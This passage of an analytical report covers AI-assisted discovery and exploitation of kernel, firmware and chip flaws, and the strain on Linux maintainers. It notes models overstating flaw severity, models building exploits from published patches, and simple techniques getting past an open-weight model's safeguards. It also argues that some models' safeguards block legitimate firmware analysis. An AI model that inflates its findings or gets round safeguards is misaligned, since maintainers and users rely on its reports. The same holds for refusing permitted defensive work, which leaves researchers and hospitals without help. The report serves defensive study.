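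The May figure is lower than April's partly because it counts false alarms. Of the 1,752 findings, 165 (9%) weren't real vulnerabilities, and another 493 (28%) were real but less severe than the model had rated them. The remaining findings, about 62%, were serious flaws. The April figure measures how often two raters chose the same label for a report. Schneier on Security called the April figure impressive but incomplete, because Anthropic hadn't said how often the model flagged sound code.

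The November comparison covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a list of bugs it has reported or plans to report. False alarms and trivial bugs would mostly have been dropped before reaching it, which makes agreement more likely. Agreement is also more likely when most findings get the same label. Claude and the firms both rated 1,079 of the 1,868 findings high, and 46% of the ratings would still match if the two sets were shuffled at random.

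The firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings (56%), compared with 96% of its high ratings. When they disagreed, Claude rated the flaw as more severe three times out of four. The firms may have seen Claude's rating before choosing their own, which could have increased agreement.

Echo's count gives the worst result, but its sample was very small. It also used a different standard, the judgment of the maintainers, who know how people install and run their software. Mythos Preview gave a critical rating to a flaw in Temporal, a program for coordinating tasks across many computers, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10. An attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it. The model rated a flaw in the storage software MinIO as critical, while an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers rated it medium. In 13 of the 14 mismatches Echo found,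 the model overstated the severity.

These errors come from not knowing how a system is used, which the source code often doesn't show. The problem would probably be worse for firmware, where the seriousness of a flaw can depend on whether the manufacturer switched a feature on or left a debug port accessible. A reviewer who doesn't know the device could easily accept an inflated rating.

A model's rating can also change between runs. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30%. Tenable sells security tools, including conventional scanners that give the same answer every time, so it has an interest in pointing out this variation.

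### The kernel's security list

The Linux kernel has a private email list for reporting urgent security flaws. Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer who helps handle these reports, described their increase in a comment quoted by Willison (2026). About two years earlier, the list received two or three reports a week. During 2025 this rose to perhaps ten a week, and the additional reports were worthless and written by AI. By early 2026 the list was receiving between five and ten reports a day, more than ten times the original rate.

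The reports had also become much better. In 2025, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, counted about one hallucinated report a week, according to LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025). By spring 2026, Tarreau said, most reports were correct. This added to the maintainers' work, because they can discard an obviously false report in minutes but have to investigate and fix a real bug. The team had to bring in more maintainers.

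Tarreau also reported that, for the first time, the team was receiving duplicate reports every day, in which two people had found the same bug. Reporters can't see what others have sent to a private list, so the team has to recognize and answer each duplicate. In May, Tarreau (2026, *Documentation*) counted about one duplicate a day, and some bugs had been reported three times. He had also asked a model running on his own computer to look for one type of bug in the networking code, and without any hint it found one that others had recently published.

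Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, complained in a public post that month that the flood of AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable" (quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great*, 2026).

Two months earlier, in March, Kroah-Hartman had said that the core Linux team could handle the workload. He was more worried about other widely used open-source projects, which usually have one to five developers, according to IT Brew's *Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech* (2026). If the kernel, with its large pool of maintainers, was struggling by May, a project with two developers would have little chance of keeping up with a similar workload.

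### New rules for reports

Torvalds proposed treating any security bug found by AI as public. Normally, people who find a security bug keep it secret until a fix is ready, so attackers don't learn of it first. One participant in the discussion, Joshua Peisach, objected that announcing a bug would draw attention to something few people knew about. Tarreau replied that if one person's model could find a bug, someone else's could too, and criminals might already be using it. He wanted to keep only the reproducer private, meaning the code or steps that trigger the bug, because less skilled attackers depend on others for it.

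The kernel's developers adopted this approach. *Security bugs*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, now tells anyone who found a bug with AI help to treat it as public but keep the reproducer off public lists. It also says they should test the reproducer, write and test a fix, keep the report short, and leave out speculation about what an attacker might do. According to the page, AI reports overload maintainers, who are "sometimes forced to ignore such reports" because the reports are of poor quality.

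Asking for a tested fix moves part of the checking from the maintainer to the reporter. It also filters out some false reports, because a person who can't reproduce the bug can't show that a fix works. The rules reduce the time that experts spend on each report, but a maintainer still has to decide whether the fix is right.

The developers revised the document again in late November, shortly before the test release Linux 7.4-rc5. According to Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, first-time reporters must now send a single report and wait for confirmation that it is in good shape before sending others. A report will probably be dropped if the reporter leaves questions unanswered for more than seven days. For a bug found with AI, the fix goes to the public lists, where automated tests and an automated reviewer can examine it, and the reproducer goes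 to the maintainers privately.

The security team still offers extra help where maintainers are few. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) says that reporters must copy in the team if two or fewer maintainers are receiving the report. However, a bug needs no private report if it is in a file that has a single maintainer and hasn't been changed for over a year. The reason given in the documentation is that hardly anyone still uses such code. This exception is a sensible way to save time, and the reasoning is probably right about most old drivers. But a lack of recent edits doesn't show that code is unused, because a device can go on running a driver for years after developers stop editing it.

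The documentation also says that if a reporter can't test a fix because testing requires rare equipment, the bug is probably not a security issue. A flaw in an unusual industrial device could meet that description and still matter a great deal to the few companies that own the device.

### Removing code nobody can check

Some developers have responded by deleting code. In April, LWN listed proposals to remove old Ethernet drivers, amateur radio support, and code for ISDN and ATM, two older kinds of network connection. The proposal to remove amateur radio support said that nobody had stepped up to help with the AI-generated reports, and that the code had to go "to protect our sanity". Developers later removed 138,161 lines of old networking code from the kernel, according to Slashdot. Rudra notes that Kroah-Hartman also removed a driver called vme_user after reports of bugs found by AI.

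This is limited evidence that a shortage of specialists affects which code survives. For many of these drivers, developers believed no one still used the hardware with current kernels, so paying an expert to maintain them would have made little sense. The amateur radio case is stronger evidence because its developers gave the lack of help as a reason.

Bugs that AI finds can be easier to get checked when an active company stands behind the code. In 2026, AI-assisted analysis found at least four flaws in the driver for Intel's graphics chips, and Intel's own security staff confirmed them, according to the Russian-language report *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026). Unlike an orphaned driver, this one has a company that employs people who know the hardware and has a commercial reason to have them check.

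The same report gives Kroah-Hartman's count of CVE entries fixed in each kernel release. The average was about 500 for versions 6.9 to 6.19, but the number passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and 1,500 with version 7.2. Most of the added flaws are low priority, and many are in old or obscure drivers, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). Developers are fixing far more bugs than before, which is good for security, but each fix also took some of their time.

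Funding for more reviewers is starting to arrive. In March, the Linux Foundation announced funding to help open-source maintainers deal with AI reports. Kroah-Hartman said then that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Foundation Announces New Funding to Bolster Open Source Security* (2026). He expected people who could help maintainers triage and process the reports to make more of a difference. His slides for an August talk, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, listed funding for a full-time developer to help the security list.

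The pressure may ease by itself. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel* reports that Torvalds has called AI-found bugs "short-term pain" with long-term benefits. In *Significant raise of reports*, rgmoore (2026) quotes Tarreau, who suspected in March that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing new ones, so the surge could be clearing a long backlog. Kroah-Hartman's slides predicted 18 difficult months, which would last until early 2028. All three forecasts assume that the supply of old bugs will run low. Better models could delay that by finding bugs that today's models miss.

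### Using AI to do the checking

AI can take over some of the sorting. In July 2026, Sultan Alsawaf, a kernel engineer at the Linux distributor CIQ, used Claude models to decide which of 481 newly published kernel flaws needed urgent attention. *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Alsawaf, 2026) describes a system in which cheap models filtered out the easy cases and a stronger one analyzed the rest.

The first stage used only the published description of each flaw and eliminated 214. The second stage was based on the fixes and eliminated another 204. A more capable model then analyzed the remaining 63 in depth and dropped 36. Finally, the model tried to disprove each of the last 27 findings. Nine flaws ended up in the report's two groups of serious cases. None needed emergency patching everywhere, but a few were urgent for people with particular equipment or settings.

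The triage cost about $192, or 40 cents per flaw, not counting later work on the report. At ten minutes per flaw (an invented figure), a specialist would have needed about 80 hours to triage all 481. Alsawaf warns that a single pass isn't reliable, and the extra rounds overturned two of the model's earlier judgements that a flaw could help a local user take control.

His results don't show how often the system dismissed a flaw that mattered, because nobody checked a sample of the 214 bugs it set aside after reading only their descriptions. The task was also easier than reviewing a candidate finding, because kernel developers had already accepted each bug and written a fix that showed where it was.

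Checking new reports is harder. Kroah-Hartman says in his slides that even the best models are wrong a quarter of the time, and Samuel's (2026) summary of the talk, in *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités*, gives a false-alarm rate of between a quarter and a third. Telling false alarms from real bugs takes deep knowledge of the code. The firms in Anthropic's program rejected only about 6% of the findings they reviewed, but those findings had been selected and came from a single company's models, while the kernel's developers receive reports from anyone using any model.

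An automatic verifier can reduce false alarms. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real, according to Carlini and colleagues, who credit tools that detect memory errors while a program runs. These tools help much less with compiled firmware or with flaws that don't cause a crash.

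## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Even after maintainers have patched a flaw, attackers can exploit it on every device that hasn't installed the fix. A device's exposure window runs from when an attacker has a usable exploit to when the device is running the fix. AI can change the timing of both events, so finding flaws faster doesn't necessarily shorten the window.

### A cloud server and a home router

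Suppose a defender finds a flaw first and publishes a fix. Attackers can then study the fix and write an exploit. Counting from the day the fix becomes public,

exposure window = time to install the fix − time to write the exploit.

If writing the exploit takes longer than installing the fix, attackers have no window. The time the defender spends finding the flaw doesn't change the window's length, because finding it a month sooner just starts both steps a month earlier.

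Faster discovery helps the defender when an attacker already has an exploit for a flaw the defender doesn't know about. The attacker can keep using the exploit until the defender has found the flaw, written a fix and installed it.

The table compares the two cases using invented numbers. Writing the fix takes 10 days in both. The cloud company installs the fix 3 days after it becomes public. The router's manufacturer takes 120 days to build and test new firmware, and the owner installs it 60 days later, 180 days in total.

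| | Cloud server | Home router |
|---|---|---|
| Defender finds the flaw first; exploit takes 21 days | no exposure | 159 days |
| Defender finds the flaw first; exploit takes 1 day | 2 days | 179 days |
| Attacker has an exploit; defender finds the flaw after 100 days | 113 days | 290 days |
| Attacker has an exploit; defender finds the flaw after 10 days | 23 days | 200 days |

When the attacker has a head start, finding the flaw 90 days sooner cuts the server's exposure by 80% but the router's by only 31%. If the manufacturer has stopped updating the router, it stays exposed until the owner replaces it.

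### Finding and confirming flaws

An attacker can stop searching at the first useful flaw, but a defender has to keep going, because the attacker may have found a different one. Software makers have the advantage of the source code. Microsoft, for example, always has the function and data names that helped GPT-6 Sol find bugs in Windows. With Linux, both attackers and defenders can read the source code.

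Large companies can also pay for more vulnerability searching than most attackers can. After Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, 21 organizations tracked by Epoch AI published 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. The model may not account for the whole increase, because Anthropic's program included up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

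Attackers can confirm a flaw more easily than defenders, because they can run the exploit and see whether it works. A false lead wastes only some of their time and computing. Defenders have to judge every report they receive, which is how the backlogs at Anthropic's program and on the kernel's security list arose. A manufacturer at least has the device and the equipment to test it. Skill at writing exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models.

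### Writing the exploit or the repair

Turning a published fix into an exploit used to take scarce experts weeks. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 already patched flaws took a month or more to exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues gave Claude models 21 recent patches for the Windows kernel, without its source code. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the patched flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in usage fees. It turned eight into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. The best of the other models, Opus 4.8, produced no complete exploit.

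Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. Companies that use such ratings to decide what to patch first may therefore leave dangerous flaws until last.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone attacker now needs only a few thousand dollars and "no specialized expertise" is required. That is probably true of Windows for anyone with access to such a model. But the researchers had prepared a readable reconstruction of the code, a comparison of the two versions and a virtual machine that crashed at the first memory error. The tools for this preparation are free for Windows. For an obscure router, an attacker might have to get the firmware running first, which can still take a specialist.

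Attackers targeting Linux start with more information because they can read the source code. K-REPRO showed in February that AI agents could reproduce about half of a set of kernel flaws from their patches. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel flaws and built 948 working exploits that increase a user's privileges, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

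Restricting the strongest models doesn't keep the ability to build working attacks away from attackers for long. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. It built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although preparing the experiment brought the total to more than $100,000. Similar attempts on Chrome failed, and the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw.

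The result weakens the old precaution of keeping bug reports private after a fix. Mozilla ordinarily withholds detailed reports for several months to protect people who update late, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. This helps less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix itself.

Defenders have to repair a flaw without breaking anything else. A cloud company can usually undo a bad update quickly, but a bad firmware update may leave a router unable to start, so its manufacturer has good reason to test slowly. AI can help write fixes. GPT-6 Cyber, for example, suggested fixes for 81 Firefox flaws. One good fix can protect every device that receives it, whereas an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

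### How long fixes take to arrive

Windows computers get fixes fairly quickly. Microsoft's Autopatch service, which manages updates for organizations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the computers in a fleet and forces a restart on day 11, according to Xiao and colleagues. Mythos Preview would still have finished all eight exploits before any of those computers received the patch.

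Fixes can take much longer to reach phones. *Aftershock* (2026) measured the delay for 17 Linux kernel flaws that its researchers had exploited on Android. Google's Pixel phones received fixes for eight of them, a median of 149.5 days and at most 262 days after the flaw became public. The other nine were still unfixed in the latest release examined, a median of 94 days after disclosure.

Most of the Pixel delay came between the fix reaching Google's common Android kernel and reaching the phones. Finding flaws sooner wouldn't shorten that stage. Google makes both the phone and its version of the kernel, so companies that depend on several suppliers could easily be slower. But the sample is small, and the figures don't show whether testing, release schedules or a lack of staff caused the delay.

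Organizations also leave available fixes uninstalled. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) covers the telecom company Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, which found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities CISA lists as already exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted research, so AI probably didn't cause the slowdown. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, blames the growing number of vulnerabilities. If Eclypsium is right, AI could lengthen the delay by finding more flaws.

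Attackers often target firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network. In Verizon's 2025 report, these devices accounted for 22% of the attacks that exploited a vulnerability, up from 3% the year before, according to SecurityWeek. Organizations had fully fixed only about 54% of the exploited flaws in such devices. These devices usually have an administrator to install updates, whereas home routers often depend on owners who never think about them.

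Some devices never get a fix. *TORCHLIGHT* (2025), a study of real attacks on internet-connected devices, found that attackers tended to choose old products. One was a D-Link storage device with six previously unknown flaws in firmware from 2018. The researchers used a language model to help pick out attacks from network traffic, which helped them learn what attackers were exploiting. When they told D-Link about the flaws, the company confirmed that it no longer supported the device and recommended replacing it.

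A flaw in a finished chip can be just as permanent. According to Arteris' *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, a change to firmware or other software sometimes works around the flaw, often by slowing the chip or removing a feature, but many such flaws remain until someone replaces the chip. Public entries for hardware vulnerabilities rose from 2 in 2015 to 566 in 2025. Arteris sells chip-security tools, so it benefits if the problem looks urgent, and it gives no measured repair times. In May 2026, it wrote that AI models had not yet found a notable hardware flaw. MacDonald and colleagues' agents have since found five previously unknown security bugs in the OpenTitan chip design.

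### AI-assisted attacks seen so far

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first time the group found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. Criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google discovered it beforehand and worked with the software's maker, which may have prevented the attack.

The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular web-based tool for managing computers, rather than attacking a kernel or firmware. It worked only for someone who already had a valid password. The developer had made a logic error of a kind that language models are good at noticing and fuzzers tend to miss.

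In the clearest firmware case Google describes, a group it calls UNC2814 was doing research rather than carrying out an attack. The group told Gemini to act as a security expert and asked for help finding flaws in embedded devices, including TP-Link routers. Google doesn't report that the group found a usable flaw. Other attackers experimented with an add-on that gives a model lessons from more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities, to make it analyze code more like an experienced specialist. Attackers may be short of specialists too, and they are also trying to use written knowledge in place of specialists.

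Fully automated attacks have begun. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

No confirmed AI-assisted attack on a kernel or firmware appears to be public, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. Google recognized AI's work in the May case partly because the code contained tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score. An attacker can delete such clues, and a finished exploit in machine code may never contain them. Few people check their home router for intruders, so an attack on one is also less likely to be discovered.

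### How much time early access gives defenders

Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations (about 50, according to Schneier on Security) so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The program found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported on September 29, about five months after the program began, that similarly capable models had arrived.

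They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and report that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The Firefox experiment supports their concern, because Ament and colleagues triggered no refusals.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page estimates that, as of October 2026, open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. For earlier models, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. A gap of a few months can still be a large gap in ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model, significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

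These estimates cover hacking in general, and the gap for firmware could be larger or smaller. Epoch AI described about fifteen benchmarks in the June version of its cybersecurity index. Kernel tasks appear in only one description, the one for ExploitGym, and firmware appears in none.

Six or seven months is plenty of time to patch a cloud server but may not be enough for a phone. The median kernel bug found by syzbot took 35 days to fix, and the median Pixel fix took about 150 days from disclosure, for a total of roughly 185 days. If a defender found a kernel flaw on the first day of early access, the fix might reach Pixel phones just as open-weight models caught up. The fix for a flaw found three months later would arrive after they had caught up. This total is only a rough guide because the two medians come from different sets of flaws.

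The lead also helps only those who get access. The program's members include Apple, Microsoft, Broadcom and the Linux Foundation. Even giving the model to a supplier has limits. Broadcom says it fixed the Wi-Fi flaw that Kaiser found back in 2018, but the fix never reached the routers. Early access could help Broadcom find its next flaw sooner, but dozens of router makers would still have to ship the repair.

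In a Globe and Mail essay reposted on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie call for giving access to academics and to specialists in fields such as medical devices and control systems. They argue that 50 companies can't replace the expertise spread across the research community. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai makes a similar case for open-source developers and small security teams. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai limited access to GLM-5.3 only temporarily, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register for their most capable security models.

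Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that advances in freely available models had made the debate about restricting Mythos irrelevant. This claim is too strong for servers, because half a year is enough time to fix many flaws, but it is more accurate for devices that take at least that long to update.

### Safeguards that block firmware defenders

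Some safeguards block the binary analysis that firmware defenders need. For example, Fable 5.1's safeguards stop it from searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities.

The rules for the earlier Fable 5 were less explicit. Anthropic's published list of what that model's safeguards were meant to block has no entry for firmware or compiled programs in general. The list allows fixing known flaws and taking malicious software apart. It blocks writing exploits and searching for flaws that other widely available models can't find. It also blocks security assessments of industrial control systems, though this is one of the areas where specialists are hardest to replace.

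The ban on exploits hinders firmware defenders more than defenders with source code, who can often confirm a memory error automatically. A firmware researcher often has to show that a flaw has an effect on the running device, and the safeguards may classify that as writing an exploit.

These rules affect manufacturers less because they have their own source code. The rules most affect independent researchers and the security teams of organizations that use the devices, such as hospitals. These researchers and teams can apply for access to a less restricted model, but the Arizona State researchers found that safeguards hindered their work even after a company had verified them. Otherwise, like attackers, they can use an open-weight model that is some months behind.

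There is still a reasonable case for blocking this work. If a router's manufacturer has gone out of business, a researcher who finds a flaw in the router can warn its owners but can't send them a fix, while an attacker can use the flaw immediately. The case is weaker for a device that still gets updates, because an outside specialist's report could lead to a repair for everyone. A rule that distinguished between these two kinds of device would probably serve defenders better than a ban on analyzing compiled programs.

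### Will defenders come out ahead?

Anthropic expects AI to give defenders a lasting advantage eventually, because the same models that find flaws can also fix them and write new software with fewer flaws. According to the website mythos.one, Anthropic compares these models to fuzzers, which attackers also used but which ended up helping defenders more. Anthropic also says the transition may be "tumultuous".

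The lead maintainer of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, said he saw no sign that Mythos Preview found problems better than earlier tools. Epoch AI reports that the model found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. This is evidence against the model being a great leap at finding flaws. It also suggests that repeated searching can leave little for the next model to find, as Anthropic's argument requires. A better model might still find flaws in curl that all these tools missed.

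Schneier is unconvinced by the results so far. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic's dashboard shows that the share of reported flaws with a patch rose from about 6% in May to 12% in November. This weakens his objection somewhat, but most of the flaws remain unpatched.

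The strength of each side's argument depends on the layer. Anthropic's case is strongest for kernels on servers and ordinary computers, where defenders can test a fix in a virtual machine and deliver it within days. They can also gradually rewrite old code in languages that prevent most memory errors, as Xiao and colleagues recommend. But for now, a published kernel fix may let attackers build an exploit within hours, so defenders benefit only if they install updates much faster than most organizations do.

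Phones are in between. Google can repair the kernel for every Pixel, but the measured delays leave attackers months to exploit the bug that each published fix reveals. If Google could test and ship kernel fixes in two weeks, phones would be much more like servers.

Attackers probably have the advantage on routers and industrial devices, and better bug-finding won't change this unless updates improve. Models may be weakest on such unfamiliar software, as Schneier and Lie argue, which would give these devices some protection from AI-assisted attacks. But that protection may already be fading, since GPT-6 Astra did very well on SRE-Bench, which includes some compiled firmware.

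AI may make less difference to the worst-protected devices than this suggests. Attackers were already breaking into a storage device that D-Link had abandoned, without any evident help from AI, so another exploit for it would add little. AI could make more difference to devices that used to be safe because few people knew how to attack them, such as specialized medical or factory equipment that hospitals and companies can update only during planned maintenance.

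Chips are the clearest case where the advantage depends on timing. Before manufacture, the designers have the full register-transfer level (RTL) code, can simulate a repair and can correct the flaw in every chip they sell. After manufacture, an attacker who finds the same flaw may be able to exploit it in chips that nobody can fix. A company that uses AI to search its designs for flaws therefore gains most by doing so before manufacture, while attackers without access to the design still have to study the finished chip.
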